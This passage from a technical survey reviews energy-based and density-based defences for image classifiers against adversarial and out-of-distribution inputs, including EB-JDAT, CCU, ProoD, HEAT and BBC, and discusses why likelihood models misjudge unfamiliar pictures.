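DAT's energy was a worse detector than its label confidence in three of the four tests, although the energy separated uniform noise almost perfectly. RATIO did best, as expected from a loss that targets this problem. But among classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, it was slightly behind adversarial training at detecting both house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures. These results suggest that a network can generate convincing pictures without having a useful penalty for unlikely ones.

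### Modelling clean and attacked pictures together

Energy-based joint distribution adversarial training (EB-JDAT), which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps JEM's Langevin sampling and adds a model of attacked pictures. It splits the joint probability of a clean picture x, an attacked copy x̃ and a label y into three factors:

p(x, x̃, y) = p(y|x̃, x) · p(x̃|x) · p(x)

Each factor contributes one part of the weight update:

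1. For p(x), the method lowers the energy of training pictures and raises the energy of Langevin samples, as JEM does.
2. For p(x̃|x), it starts near the training picture and takes five steps within a per-pixel limit of 8/255 that raise the energy of the picture with its correct label. The weight update then reduces the difference in energy between the attacked copy and the original.
3. For p(y|x̃, x), it lowers the classification loss on the attacked copy.

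The second part follows from the premise that attacks move pictures into high-energy regions. This premise holds for the joint energy, which this search raises, but not always for the marginal energy.

The strongest version reached 90.37% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.12% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The paper's introduction gives the AutoAttack figure as 68.76%, but the results table lists that number under a weaker attack, 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The best of the nine adversarial training methods compared scored 55.52% under AutoAttack. Methods that add at least a million generated images to the training set came closer, at up to 63.38%. EB-JDAT's FID was 27.42, much worse than DAT's.

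An ablation on a slightly weaker version shows what each part contributes:

| Parts used | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | FID | Training collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 | Epoch 41 |
| Labels and attacked pictures | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 | None |
| Labels, attacked pictures and p(x) | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 | None |

Modelling the attacked pictures prevents the collapse and adds 1.7 points of robust accuracy, while modelling p(x) adds half a point of clean accuracy and no robustness. The energy terms cannot explain the whole lead over other methods, because the label part alone, which Jiang and colleagues describe as standard adversarial training, already provides most of it. It is unclear why this version does so much better than the adversarial training methods in their main comparison.

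The full version of the same model also scored almost the same under projected gradient descent (64.88%) as under AutoAttack (64.78%), while most of the other methods scored three to eight points lower under AutoAttack. The small gap could mean that the model is robust or that its gradients misdirect both attacks. Jiang and colleagues ran AutoAttack without adjusting it to their defence, so an adaptive attack would be a useful check.

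### What outside data does each method need?

Training an energy does not always require pictures from outside the data distribution:

| Method | Data besides the labelled training set |
|---|---|
| JEM | None, since sampling starts from random noise |
| EB-JDAT | None |
| WEAT and ATENT | None |
| ACET, as Hein and colleagues used it | Noise pictures |
| RATIO | 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
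| DAT | The same collection for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 300,000 pictures from the Open Images collection for ImageNet |

Like Prior Networks, RATIO and the energy fine-tuning that Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020 depend on outside pictures to define what counts as unfamiliar. DAT uses outside pictures only as starting points for its search, and the choice of pictures matters less. When Yin and colleagues cut the ImageNet set from 300,000 pictures to 1,000, robust accuracy fell only from 34.84% to 34.22%. They also trained DAT on CIFAR-10 by starting the search from pure noise, with larger steps and a longer search. Robust accuracy was 75.03%, about the same as with photographs, and the FID was 11.98.

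## How can a trained classifier penalise unlikely inputs?

The methods in the last section all adjust the classifier's own weights. Designers who have only a finished classifier, or who can't afford to train it again, can leave it unchanged and multiply its output by a penalty based on the picture's energy. Each label k then gets the score

s_k(x) = p(y = k | x) · exp(−E(x)/T)

As noted earlier, this can't change which label ranks first, because the penalty cancels in any comparison between two labels j and k:

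s_j(x) / s_k(x) = p(y = j | x) / p(y = k | x)

Rescaling the scores to add up to one removes the penalty. Suppose a classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.8 for "truck" and 0.2 for "frog", and the penalty factor is 0.01. The penalised scores are 0.008 and 0.002, and dividing them by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2 again.

Such a penalty is therefore useful only if the probability it takes from the labels goes to a noncommittal answer or a rejection. Neither corrects a wrong label. If an attack makes the classifier label a frog as a truck, the penalised classifier either still labels it a truck, but with low confidence, or gives it no label.

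Correcting the label requires either a penalty that differs between classes or a change to the picture itself. Suppose a density model makes the picture above ten times as likely under "frog" as under "truck". Multiplying the frog probability by 10 raises its score to 2, while truck stays at 0.8, so the label changes to "frog" with a probability of 0.71. But this counts the picture's evidence twice, because p(y|x) already depends on x. A generative classifier avoids this by multiplying the densities by the class frequencies instead of by p(y|x). If frogs and trucks are equally common, it gives "frog" a probability of 0.91.

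### Lowering confidence with a mixture

One principled way to lower confidence is to assume that each picture comes from one of two sources. With probability π it comes from the data distribution, and otherwise it comes from an outside source whose pictures have nothing to do with the K labels, so that each label gets a probability of 1/K. The combined prediction is

p(y|x) = w(x) · p(y|x, in) + (1 − w(x)) / K

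Here p(y|x, in) is the classifier's ordinary output, and w(x) is the probability that x came from the data distribution. Bayes' rule gives w(x) in terms of the two densities:

w(x) / (1 − w(x)) = [π / (1 − π)] · r(x), where r(x) = p(x|in) / p(x|out)

For example, a classifier with ten labels might give a picture's label a confidence of 0.99, with π = 0.9. If the picture is 100 times as likely under the data distribution as under the outside source, the odds that it came from the data distribution are 9 × 100, or 900 to 1, and the confidence barely changes. If the picture is instead 100 times as likely under the outside source, those odds are 0.09 to 1 and the confidence falls sharply.

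| Density ratio r(x) | w(x) | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.11 |

The ranking of the labels still can't change, because the gap between any two labels is w(x) times the original gap, and w(x) is always positive.

The formula becomes a Gibbs penalty if p(x|in) is a Gibbs distribution and the outside source spreads its pictures evenly over pixel space. In that case

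w(x) = 1 / [1 + exp((E(x) − E₀)/T)]

where E₀ is the energy at which the two sources are equally probable. The normaliser Z, which cancels when we compare two pictures, does not cancel here. It becomes part of E₀, so a designer has to estimate E₀ or choose it by hand.

With real images, this correction acts almost like a switch, because densities over thousands of pixel values differ by enormous factors. It is also sensitive to errors in the density model. If the log-density is off by 0.01 per pixel value, always in the same direction, the errors over 3,072 values add up to about 31, which changes r(x) by a factor of 2 × 10¹³.

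### Guarantees of low confidence

In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) used this mixture to fix the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), models each source with a mixture of 100 Gaussians. They preferred Gaussians to more powerful generative networks because there is no direct way to control those networks' likelihoods far from the data.

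A simplified case shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose that each source is a single Gaussian around the same centre, with a standard deviation of 1 for the data and 2 for the outside source. At distance D from the centre, in n dimensions,

log r = n log 2 − (3/8) D²

In 3,072 dimensions, the ratio falls to 1 at a distance of about 75, which is between typical data points at about 55 and typical outside points at about 111. Beyond 75, the ratio drops towards zero very quickly. There, w(x) goes to zero and every label's probability ends up near 1/K, even if the network's own confidence approaches 1.

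The general theorem assumes that every outside Gaussian is wider than every data Gaussian. For any chosen ε, it gives an explicit distance from the training pictures beyond which no label's probability can exceed (1 + ε)/K.

A second guarantee covers a whole ball of radius R around a chosen picture. Moving within the ball can bring the picture at most R closer to each data Gaussian and take it at most R farther from each outside one. This puts an upper limit b on the density ratio anywhere in the ball. With π = 0.5, which is the value Meinke and Hein used, the confidence in the ball is at most

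(b + 1/K) / (b + 1)

The bound holds for any network, even one whose own confidence is 1 everywhere. With ten labels, b must be below about 1/89 to guarantee a confidence under 0.11.

Meinke and Hein used such balls to test other detection methods. They started from random noise around which CCU guaranteed a confidence within 10% of 1/K, then searched the same balls for the pictures that the other methods scored as most familiar. Each method, on at least one dataset, scored some noise picture as more familiar than the median ordinary picture. Noise is an easy case, however, and if the Gaussian mixtures give a high density ratio to a photograph of an unfamiliar animal, the bound allows the classifier to be fully confident about it.

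Meinke and Hein trained CCU's classifier and both mixtures together, on the labelled pictures and on outside pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, so CCU is not purely a post-training method. Without the densities, their loss reduces to the kind that ACET uses to train on outside pictures.

ProoD, the method in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021), separates the two parts. A binary discriminator, a network that distinguishes in-distribution from out-of-distribution pictures, supplies w(x) directly, so any proven upper limit on its output also limits the confidence. For example, with ten classes, if w(x) is at most 0.2 throughout a ball, no label's probability can exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 there.

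In one experiment, ProoD's discriminator was attached to an existing robust ResNet-18 without retraining the classifier, which had a robust accuracy of 58.5% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations up to 8/255. The formula preserves the ranking of the labels, so clean and robust accuracy could not change, and ProoD could not correct any labels that an attack had changed. The classifier was already good at resisting attacks on out-of-distribution images, and the discriminator did not make its detection worse, so the main gain here was probably the guarantee.

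### Rejection by density over pixels

To reject unlikely inputs, the system needs only a threshold γ, and it gives no label to any picture with E(x) > γ. Designers often set γ so that 95% of ordinary pictures pass. Their main choice is whether to compute the energy from the pixels, the classifier's internal features or its logits.

Yingzhen Li, Bradshaw and Sharma worked mainly with pixels in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*. Their "deep Bayes" classifiers use variational autoencoders to estimate log p(x, y) for each label y. These estimates determine the label through Bayes' rule, and the detectors reuse them:

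- Marginal detection rejects a picture if −log p(x) is too high.
- Logit detection rejects it if −log p(x, y) is too high for the predicted label y, with a separate threshold for each class.
- Divergence detection rejects it if its label probabilities differ too much from the average for training pictures of the predicted class.

Each threshold is the average value on the training data plus some multiple of the standard deviation. The experiments used a multiple at which 5% of clean training pictures failed.

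Marginal and logit detection give similar scores when the generative classifier supplies the label. Since p(x) is the sum of p(x, y) over the K labels, the largest term is at least 1/K of the total. The classifier predicts the label with the largest term, so log p(x) and log p(x, y) for that label differ by at most log K, or 2.3 for ten classes. Logit detection can add much more when a separate network supplies the label. For example, if an attack makes the network label a cat as a dog, the image may be fairly likely overall but very unlikely as a dog.

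The first tests used attacks designed to fool the classifier but not the detectors. On MNIST, the generative classifiers detected attacks when the limit on the change to each pixel value was 0.3 or more, which makes the changes easy to see. The photograph test used only two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and frogs, because two of the pixel-based models scored below 50% when classifying all ten. On these photographs, marginal and logit detection failed at a limit of 0.1, although the changes were visible and the attacks often fooled the classifier.

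Yingzhen Li and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoders' pixel-by-pixel squared error, which is a poor measure of how natural a photograph looks. When they gave the generative models features from a trained VGG16 network instead of pixels, accuracy on all ten classes rose to about 90%, and logit detection worked much better.

### Rejection by density over features

The features of a classifier are usually the numbers in its last hidden layer, from which it computes the logits. There are far fewer features than pixels, and the classifier has already grouped similar objects together. A common density model places one Gaussian on each class, centred on that class's average feature vector. The model's energy keeps rising with distance from the training data, so it is good at catching pictures that are very different from that data. It is worse at drawing a precise boundary, because real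 classes don't form neat Gaussian clusters. The energy computed from the logits tends to be better at drawing the boundary and worse at catching very different pictures.

HEAT, which Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keeps a simple energy of this kind and adds a learned correction:

E(z) = E_prior(z) + E_θ(z)

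Here z is the feature vector, E_prior is the Gaussian or logit energy, and E_θ is a small network of six layers. The classifier stays frozen. Each training step for the correction has four parts:

1. Draw artificial feature vectors from the simple model.
2. Move them towards lower total energy with Langevin steps.
3. Lower E_θ on real feature vectors and raise it on the artificial ones.
4. Penalise the square of E_θ, so that the correction doesn't overwhelm the simple model.

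HEAT contrasts data with samples, as JEM does, but in a much smaller space. Even CLIP, a large image model, has a feature vector of only 1,024 numbers. Because HEAT's sampler starts from the Gaussians, it has starting points in every class, which JEM's sampler lacked. HEAT also needs no outside pictures, and Lafon and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect a representative set of them.

HEAT can combine several corrected energies E_1, E_2, … into one:

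E = (1/β) · log[exp(βE_1) + exp(βE_2) + …]

Suppose two detectors give one picture energies of 2 and 8, and another picture energies of 5 and 5. At β = 1 the combined energies are 8.0 and 5.7, so the first picture looks stranger. At β = −1 they are 2.0 and 4.3, so the second looks stranger. A positive β therefore gives more weight to whichever detector gives the higher energy, and a negative β to whichever gives the lower.

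*Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Rambour and Thome, 2024) gives detailed results for an earlier version with one corrected Gaussian mixture. The table shows the share of outside pictures that each method accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones, so lower is better. For CIFAR-10, the "near" pictures come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the "far" ones are textures and house numbers. The averages also include pictures of scenes.

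| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label confidence | 57.0% | 36.0% | 48.2% | 76.1% |
| Logit energy | 45.2% | 17.8% | 32.6% | 74.3% |
| Distance to nearby training features | 42.3% | 16.7% | 32.9% | 70.7% |
| Gaussian mixture | 51.8% | 7.0% | 35.1% | 66.2% |
| Learned energy alone | 44.5% | 15.7% | 31.3% | 76.4% |
| Gaussian mixture with correction | 47.5% | 8.7% | 32.4% | 65.0% |

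The correction improves the Gaussian mixture's average on both datasets, but only by 2.7 and 1.2 points. Without the mixture, the learned energy does slightly better on CIFAR-10 but much worse on CIFAR-100, where it accepts 63.0% of far pictures compared with 27.0% for the combined version. The mixture therefore limits the harm from a badly trained energy.

The correction helps more in the full HEAT method. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the acceptance of near pictures by 4.7 points for the Gaussian energy and 3.2 points for the logit energy, and combining the corrected energies helped further. However, the earlier version let through 65% of outside pictures on CIFAR-100, which offers little protection. These benchmarks also contain no attacked pictures.

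### Rejection by density over logits

Wang (2020), in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, went one layer further and modelled the logits. The method, SDIM-logit, adapts Supervised Deep Infomax (SDIM), which trains a generative classifier from scratch. A small encoder maps the frozen classifier's logits to a new representation, where a Gaussian models each class. Training raises each picture's density under its correct class and lowers it under the others. Another loss term favours preserving the information in the logits.

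SDIM-logit chooses the class with the highest density and rejects the picture if that density is below the class's threshold. The threshold is the 1st or 2nd percentile of the densities of correctly classified training pictures. The method adds about 12,000 parameters to a classifier with 21 million. Because the densities differ between classes, its labels can differ from the original classifier's, though on CIFAR-10 a ResNet-18's accuracy only fell from 95.16% to 95.01%.

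At the 1st-percentile threshold, the ResNet-18 version rejected 4.1% of clean test pictures and 98.4% of pictures of house numbers. The original SDIM rejected 94.2% of the house numbers. These results are strong for an addition that takes little compute, but they cover only one kind of unfamiliar picture.

Results on corrupted pictures are more mixed. CIFAR-10-C contains test pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise. With a larger network, a ResNeXt-29, accuracy on these was 72.4% without rejection and 93.5% on the pictures that passed the threshold, but the method rejected 48.7% of them all. These figures imply that about half of the rejected pictures would have received the correct label, so much of the apparent gain comes from rejecting pictures that the classifier could handle.

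Wang also tested attacked pictures and found that rejection became more frequent as the attack limit rose from 4/255 to 8/255. The attack was standard projected gradient descent, which often produces extreme logits and was not designed to avoid rejection. A density over logits depends only on a picture's ten logits, so an attacked picture of a frog is accepted if its logits resemble those of an ordinary picture of a truck.

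### Adding a Bayesian component

Wang and Diao (2023), in *Post-train Black-box Defense via Bayesian Boundary Correction*, also leave the classifier frozen but try to correct its labels. Their method (BBC) passes the logits f(x) through a small two-layer network h and adds the result back:

new logits = f(x) + h(f(x))

BBC samples the weights of five such networks with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and averages the networks' predictions. Sampling these weights is much easier than sampling those of the whole classifier.

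The training objective is an energy-based model of a clean picture x, an attacked copy x̃ and their label y:

p(x, x̃, y) ∝ exp(f_y(x) + f_y(x̃) − λ · d(x, x̃))

Here f_y is the corrected logit of the label, and d measures how different the two pictures look. BBC treats attacked copies as likely if they stay close to real data, which is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind a Gibbs penalty. It trains the added networks to give these copies the correct label.

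The distance d can also encode prior knowledge. For photographs, Wang and Diao use d to compare features from a separate trained network. BBC grew out of the defence in *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2022), which protects classifiers that recognise human activities from moving skeletons. There, d compares the positions, velocities and accelerations of the joints. It also compares bone lengths, because a real person's bones do not change length between frames.

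BBC's results on CIFAR-10 look very strong at first. A large Wide ResNet with BBC had 94.7% clean accuracy and 93.7% accuracy after 50 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255. The adversarially trained networks in the same comparison scored between 50% and 61% after 20 steps.

AutoAttack gives a very different picture. Wang and Diao found that BBC struggled against it and proposed two changes. One was to add random noise to each picture before classifying it, which left 6.3% or 13.3% accuracy at 8/255, depending on the amount of noise. The stronger noise also lowered clean accuracy to 85.2%. The other was to start from a JEM classifier:

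| Attack at 8/255 | JEM | JEM with BBC |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with the usual loss | 6.6% | 85.4% |
| APGD with a loss based on gaps between logits | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change | 10.9% | 74.4% |
| Square, which uses no gradients | 18.7% | 44.8% |
| All four together (AutoAttack) | 5.5% | 15.5% |

BBC makes the first attack far less effective, but changing only that attack's loss lowers accuracy from 85.4% to 22.7%. Square was the weakest of the four attacks on plain JEM, but it is stronger than two of the three gradient-based attacks against BBC. This suggests that BBC mostly makes the gradients misleading, and that its real gain is at most the ten points in the last row.

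Wang and Diao argue that BBC does not hide its gradients, because one-step attacks are weaker than iterative ones and larger changes do more damage. A defence can pass both checks and still have misleading gradients. Wang and Diao also report that accuracy under APGD rises from 15.9% with one added network to 88.7% with five, while the average gradient shrinks towards zero. They take this as support for the vanishing-gradient theory of Bayesian networks, but after the corrections that Feng and colleagues made to similar experiments, it looks more like a sign that BBC's gradients are misleading.

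A simpler reason to doubt that BBC could restore an ordinary classifier's accuracy is that the added networks receive only the ten logits. If an attacked image of a frog and a normal image of a truck have the same logits, no function of those logits can give them different labels.

The skeleton results are more encouraging. On the largest of three datasets, BBC kept 11% to 51% accuracy under an attack of up to 1,000 steps that reduced the undefended classifiers to below 1%. It also needed 12.5% to 70% less training time than the other defences because it never retrains the main network.

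### Attacks that take the detector into account

A detector can stop an attack by rejecting the picture even when the classifier labels it wrongly, so the fair measure is the share of pictures that get a wrong label and also pass the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner made the standard case for measuring this share with adaptive attacks, which are designed with a specific detector in mind. Such attacks could bypass all ten of the published detection methods they examined.

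Following that work, Yingzhen Li and colleagues attacked the deep Bayes classifier and its detectors together. A weight in the attack's objective controlled how much avoiding detection counted. The table shows results for their most robust model on MNIST, with a limit of 0.2 and logit detection. The last column is the share of digits given a wrong label multiplied by the share of those that escape detection.

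| Weight on avoiding detection | Correct label | Successful attacks detected | Wrong label and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

There is a real trade-off between breaking the classifier and breaking the detector, but the attack with a weight of 1 broke both on more than a fifth of the digits. Their conclusion that an attacker cannot break both at once is therefore too strong. The attack may also have been needlessly weak. Its published formula evaluates the detector at y, which is also the symbol for the correct label. If the code did this too, avoiding detection meant moving the digit back towards its correct class.

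On the aeroplane and frog photographs, with a limit of 0.1, the defence did much worse. The attack reduced two of the models to about 60% and 30% accuracy, and logit detection caught only about 6% and 1%. At least a third of the pictures were therefore misclassified without being detected for one model, and more than two thirds for the other. Yingzhen Li and colleagues suspect that the attack found a "hole" near the data where the model's density is high but real photographs do not occur.

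An adaptive attack also weakened the 2025 anomaly detector described earlier. RATIO's label confidence held up best among the scores Yin and colleagues compared on attacked images of house numbers, because RATIO is trained against attacks on out-of-distribution images. Adding a detector to a frozen classifier does not by itself provide that training.

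## Can a density model be trusted to tell which inputs are unlikely?

Most of the penalties in the last section need a density model that gives unfamiliar pictures a higher energy, that is, a lower likelihood, than ordinary ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that such models often do the opposite. Even without an attacker, the models gave some collections of unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood than the pictures they had trained on.

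### House numbers and photographs

Their main model was Glow, a flow model. A flow passes a picture x through a series of invertible steps f, which produce a vector of the same length, and assumes that this vector follows a simple density p_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the picture is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last part, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. A flow therefore gives an exact density, with no Z to estimate.

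Papers usually report results for such models in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means the image is more likely under the model.

| Glow trained on | New pictures from the same collection | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The CIFAR-10 gap is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values, or about 3,300 bits per image. At T = 1, the average energy of a house number is about 2,290 lower than that of a CIFAR-10 picture, so a Gibbs penalty would favour the house number by a factor of about 10⁹⁹⁴.

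Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Glow on celebrity faces or on ImageNet and tested it on house numbers. They also found it with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. The PixelCNN result is a problem for the *PixelDefend* test, which gives a picture a low p-value only if few training pictures are less likely than it is. A house number would be rated more likely than most of the training pictures, so it would easily pass the test.

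The effect occurs in only one direction, as a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures than to house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the likelihood gap was present throughout.

The volume term was the first suspect, since it accounted for the house numbers' advantage in the standard Glow. But a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every picture still preferred house numbers. For this version, Nalisnick and colleagues derived a rough approximation. If two collections have the same average picture, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is about

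½ × curvature of log p × (variance of the unfamiliar pictures − variance of the training pictures)

summed over pixel values. The curvature is negative for a Gaussian p_z, whatever weights the network has learned, so the collection with less variance gets the higher likelihood. House numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and less variance in all three colour channels. In their phrase, the house numbers "sit inside of" CIFAR-10. The approximation also predicts that fading a picture towards grey should make it more likely, and it did. Pictures of a single flat colour were the most likely of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

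### Typicality

A picture can have very high density under a model and still be very unusual, as happens with a high-dimensional Gaussian. Take a standard Gaussian over 3,072 numbers, centred on a plain grey picture. The density is highest at the centre and falls with distance r as exp(−r²/2), but the amount of space at distance r grows as r³⁰⁷¹. The product of these two terms is largest near r = √3072, or about 55, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell between 53 and 58 from the centre. The grey picture has about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density of a typical sample, but samples almost never fall anywhere near it.

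Suppose another collection of pictures has the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1. Its pictures lie about 44 from the centre, well inside the shell. Under the original Gaussian, each has about 10²⁴⁰ times the probability density of a typical sample, although that Gaussian would practically never produce a picture so close to the centre.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the same thing happens in deep density models. As evidence, they point out that the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number. Their remedy is a two-sided test, which rejects pictures that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely:

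1. Average −log p(x) over the training pictures. This estimates the entropy of the model.
2. Average −log p(x) over a batch of M new pictures, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
3. Draw many batches of M pictures from a held-out set of ordinary ones, and compute the same difference for each.
4. Reject the new batch if its difference is larger than 99% of those.

For a single image, the test replaces the Gibbs penalty on E(x) with a penalty on |E(x) − average training energy|. The normaliser Z cancels in the difference, so the test also works for energy-based models.

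The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test rejected when the density model was Glow. The test wrongly rejected at most 2% of ordinary batches.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
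| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

These are good results for batches, but a classifier usually has to judge one picture at a time. One picture would be enough in the ideal Gaussian, because the energies of its samples barely vary, but the energies of real photographs vary a lot and overlap between collections.

The test also uses only the average energy, so it misses any collection whose average matches the training data's. A Glow trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 pictures almost the same range of likelihoods as faces. A PixelCNN trained on Fashion MNIST likewise gave pictures of letters almost the same range as its training data, and the test rejected only 1% of the letter batches at every batch size reported. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at 150 pictures per batch. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common, so Nalisnick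 and colleagues are wrong to explain this last failure by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100. A likelier reason is that both came from the same larger collection of small photographs and have similar colours and textures.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness. An attacked picture passes as long as its energy is near the average, and most ordinary pictures already have such an energy before the attack.

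### Densities depend on coordinates

Both tests assume that a good enough density would settle which pictures are unusual. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would not, because a density depends on how the data are written down. If an invertible function f converts x into new coordinates, then

density of f(x) = density of x / |det ∂f/∂x|

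Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

For example, suppose a single brightness value v between 0 and 1 has density 2v, so brighter values are more common. A camera could store v, v² or v³, and each can be converted into the others without losing information.

| Stored value | Density at v = 0.1 | Density at v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| v² | 1 | 1 |
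| v³ | 6.7 | 0.74 |

The bright value is nine times as likely in the first format, equally likely in the second and one-ninth as likely in the third, even though all three densities are exactly right.

Le Lan and Dinh prove three general versions of this, assuming that the density is above zero throughout a convex space:

- Some change of coordinates makes the density uniform. Neither a threshold on density nor the typicality test can then tell any two points apart.
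- For almost any scoring of the points, some change of coordinates makes the density equal to the score.
- In two or more dimensions, some change of coordinates swaps the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

The third result matters for flows and autoencoders, which convert pictures into codes with a known distribution such as a Gaussian. Even if we know that distribution exactly, it doesn't determine which pictures get codes in its unlikely regions.

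A density test can miss obvious anomalies even in natural coordinates such as pixel colours. In an example from Le Lan and Dinh, nearly all the pixels are close to black, spread over a cube of colours 10 units wide. About one in a thousand is white, from a cube 1 unit wide, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies. But the white cube has a thousandth of the black cube's probability in a thousandth of its volume, so the two have the same density, and a density test flags only the dark grey pixels.

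House numbers may be a similar case. A Glow model trained on them encodes them in only 2.057 bits per dimension, because they are smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs and occupy far less of pixel space. Suppose one picture in a million from the true data distribution were a house number. A perfect density model would then give each house number at least a millionth of the density it has among house numbers alone. That factor adds 20 bits in total, or less than 0.01 bits per dimension, so house numbers would come out at about 2.06 bits per dimension and ordinary photographs would stay at about 3.46. The model would therefore assign each house number a far higher likelihood than a typical photograph, even though house numbers as a group were extremely rare.

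Le Lan and Dinh mention concurrent work with a rival explanation, which assumes that the data distribution never produces outliers. A perfect density would then be zero for every house number in any coordinates, and the results for Glow would be due to errors in the model. This explanation is consistent, but the assumption has to be very strict. By the calculation above, a typical photograph would be more likely than a house number only if house numbers made up less than about one picture in 10¹³⁰⁰.

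The proofs apply to continuous values, but image files contain whole numbers. Relabelling a finite set of pictures can't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept this, but argue that arbitrary choices about how to divide inputs into discrete values have a similar effect. The house-number calculation also applies to discrete pictures.

To fix this, they suggest using a ratio of two densities, like the r(x) that Meinke and Hein used. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. If the outside source in the brightness example is uniform in v, the ratio is 0.2 at v = 0.1 and 1.8 at v = 0.9 in all three formats. But the designer has to state what unusual inputs look like. Using a plain density threshold also involves such a choice, because it is equivalent to thresholding a ratio whose outside source is uniform in whatever coordinates the data came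 in.

### Attacks on the density itself

An attacker can also change a picture's likelihood directly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) adapted projected gradient descent to flows by replacing the classification loss with the log-likelihood. Such an attack could make a detector reject an ordinary picture by lowering its likelihood, or accept an unfamiliar one by raising it.

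Both attacks worked on Glow. The table gives bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test pictures after the first kind of attack, with the limit on the change to each pixel value measured in brightness levels. The second-to-last column is for a model trained only on attacked pictures, and the last column is for one trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures.

| Limit | Ordinary training | Attacked pictures only | Half clean, half attacked |
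|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

In the other direction, a change of up to 8 levels brought an image of random noise to 4.2 bits per dimension, not far from the value for an ordinary photograph.

A Gaussian model explains why the likelihood can fall so fast. Starting from the mean, a change of length ε in a direction where the data have variance λ raises the energy by ε²/(2λ). A change of length 0.1 adds 0.005 if the variance is 1, but 50 if it is 0.0001, so the attack moves the picture in the direction where the data vary least. In the simplest Gaussian case, Pope and colleagues show that adversarial training doesn't change the mean but increases the variance at each round. This makes the model less sensitive, but lowers the likelihood of clean data.

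Training on a mixture largely avoids that drawback, as the table shows. But it prepares the model only for attacks that lower the likelihood, and a model that has learned to tolerate more variation might be easier to fool with unfamiliar pictures.

### What a guarantee covers

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, trained a variational autoencoder whose likelihood provably stays above a certain level under attack. An autoencoder of this kind doesn't compute log p(x) exactly. It computes a lower bound, the ELBO, which is high if the code reproduces the picture well and the distribution over codes stays close to a standard Gaussian. The proof tracks intervals through the network:

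1. Replace each pixel value with an interval that extends ε to either side.
2. Work out the range of outputs that each layer could produce from the ranges it receives. For a weighted sum, the highest output combines positive weights with the upper ends of the intervals and negative weights with the lower ends.
3. Carry the ranges through the encoder, the code and the decoder.
4. Combine the worst reconstruction error and the worst divergence from the Gaussian into a lower limit on the ELBO.

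If that limit is α, then log p(x′) is at least α for every picture x′ whose pixel values are each within ε of those in x. Training maximises this limit instead of the ELBO.

The guarantee is expensive on photographs. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and a higher ELBO is better.

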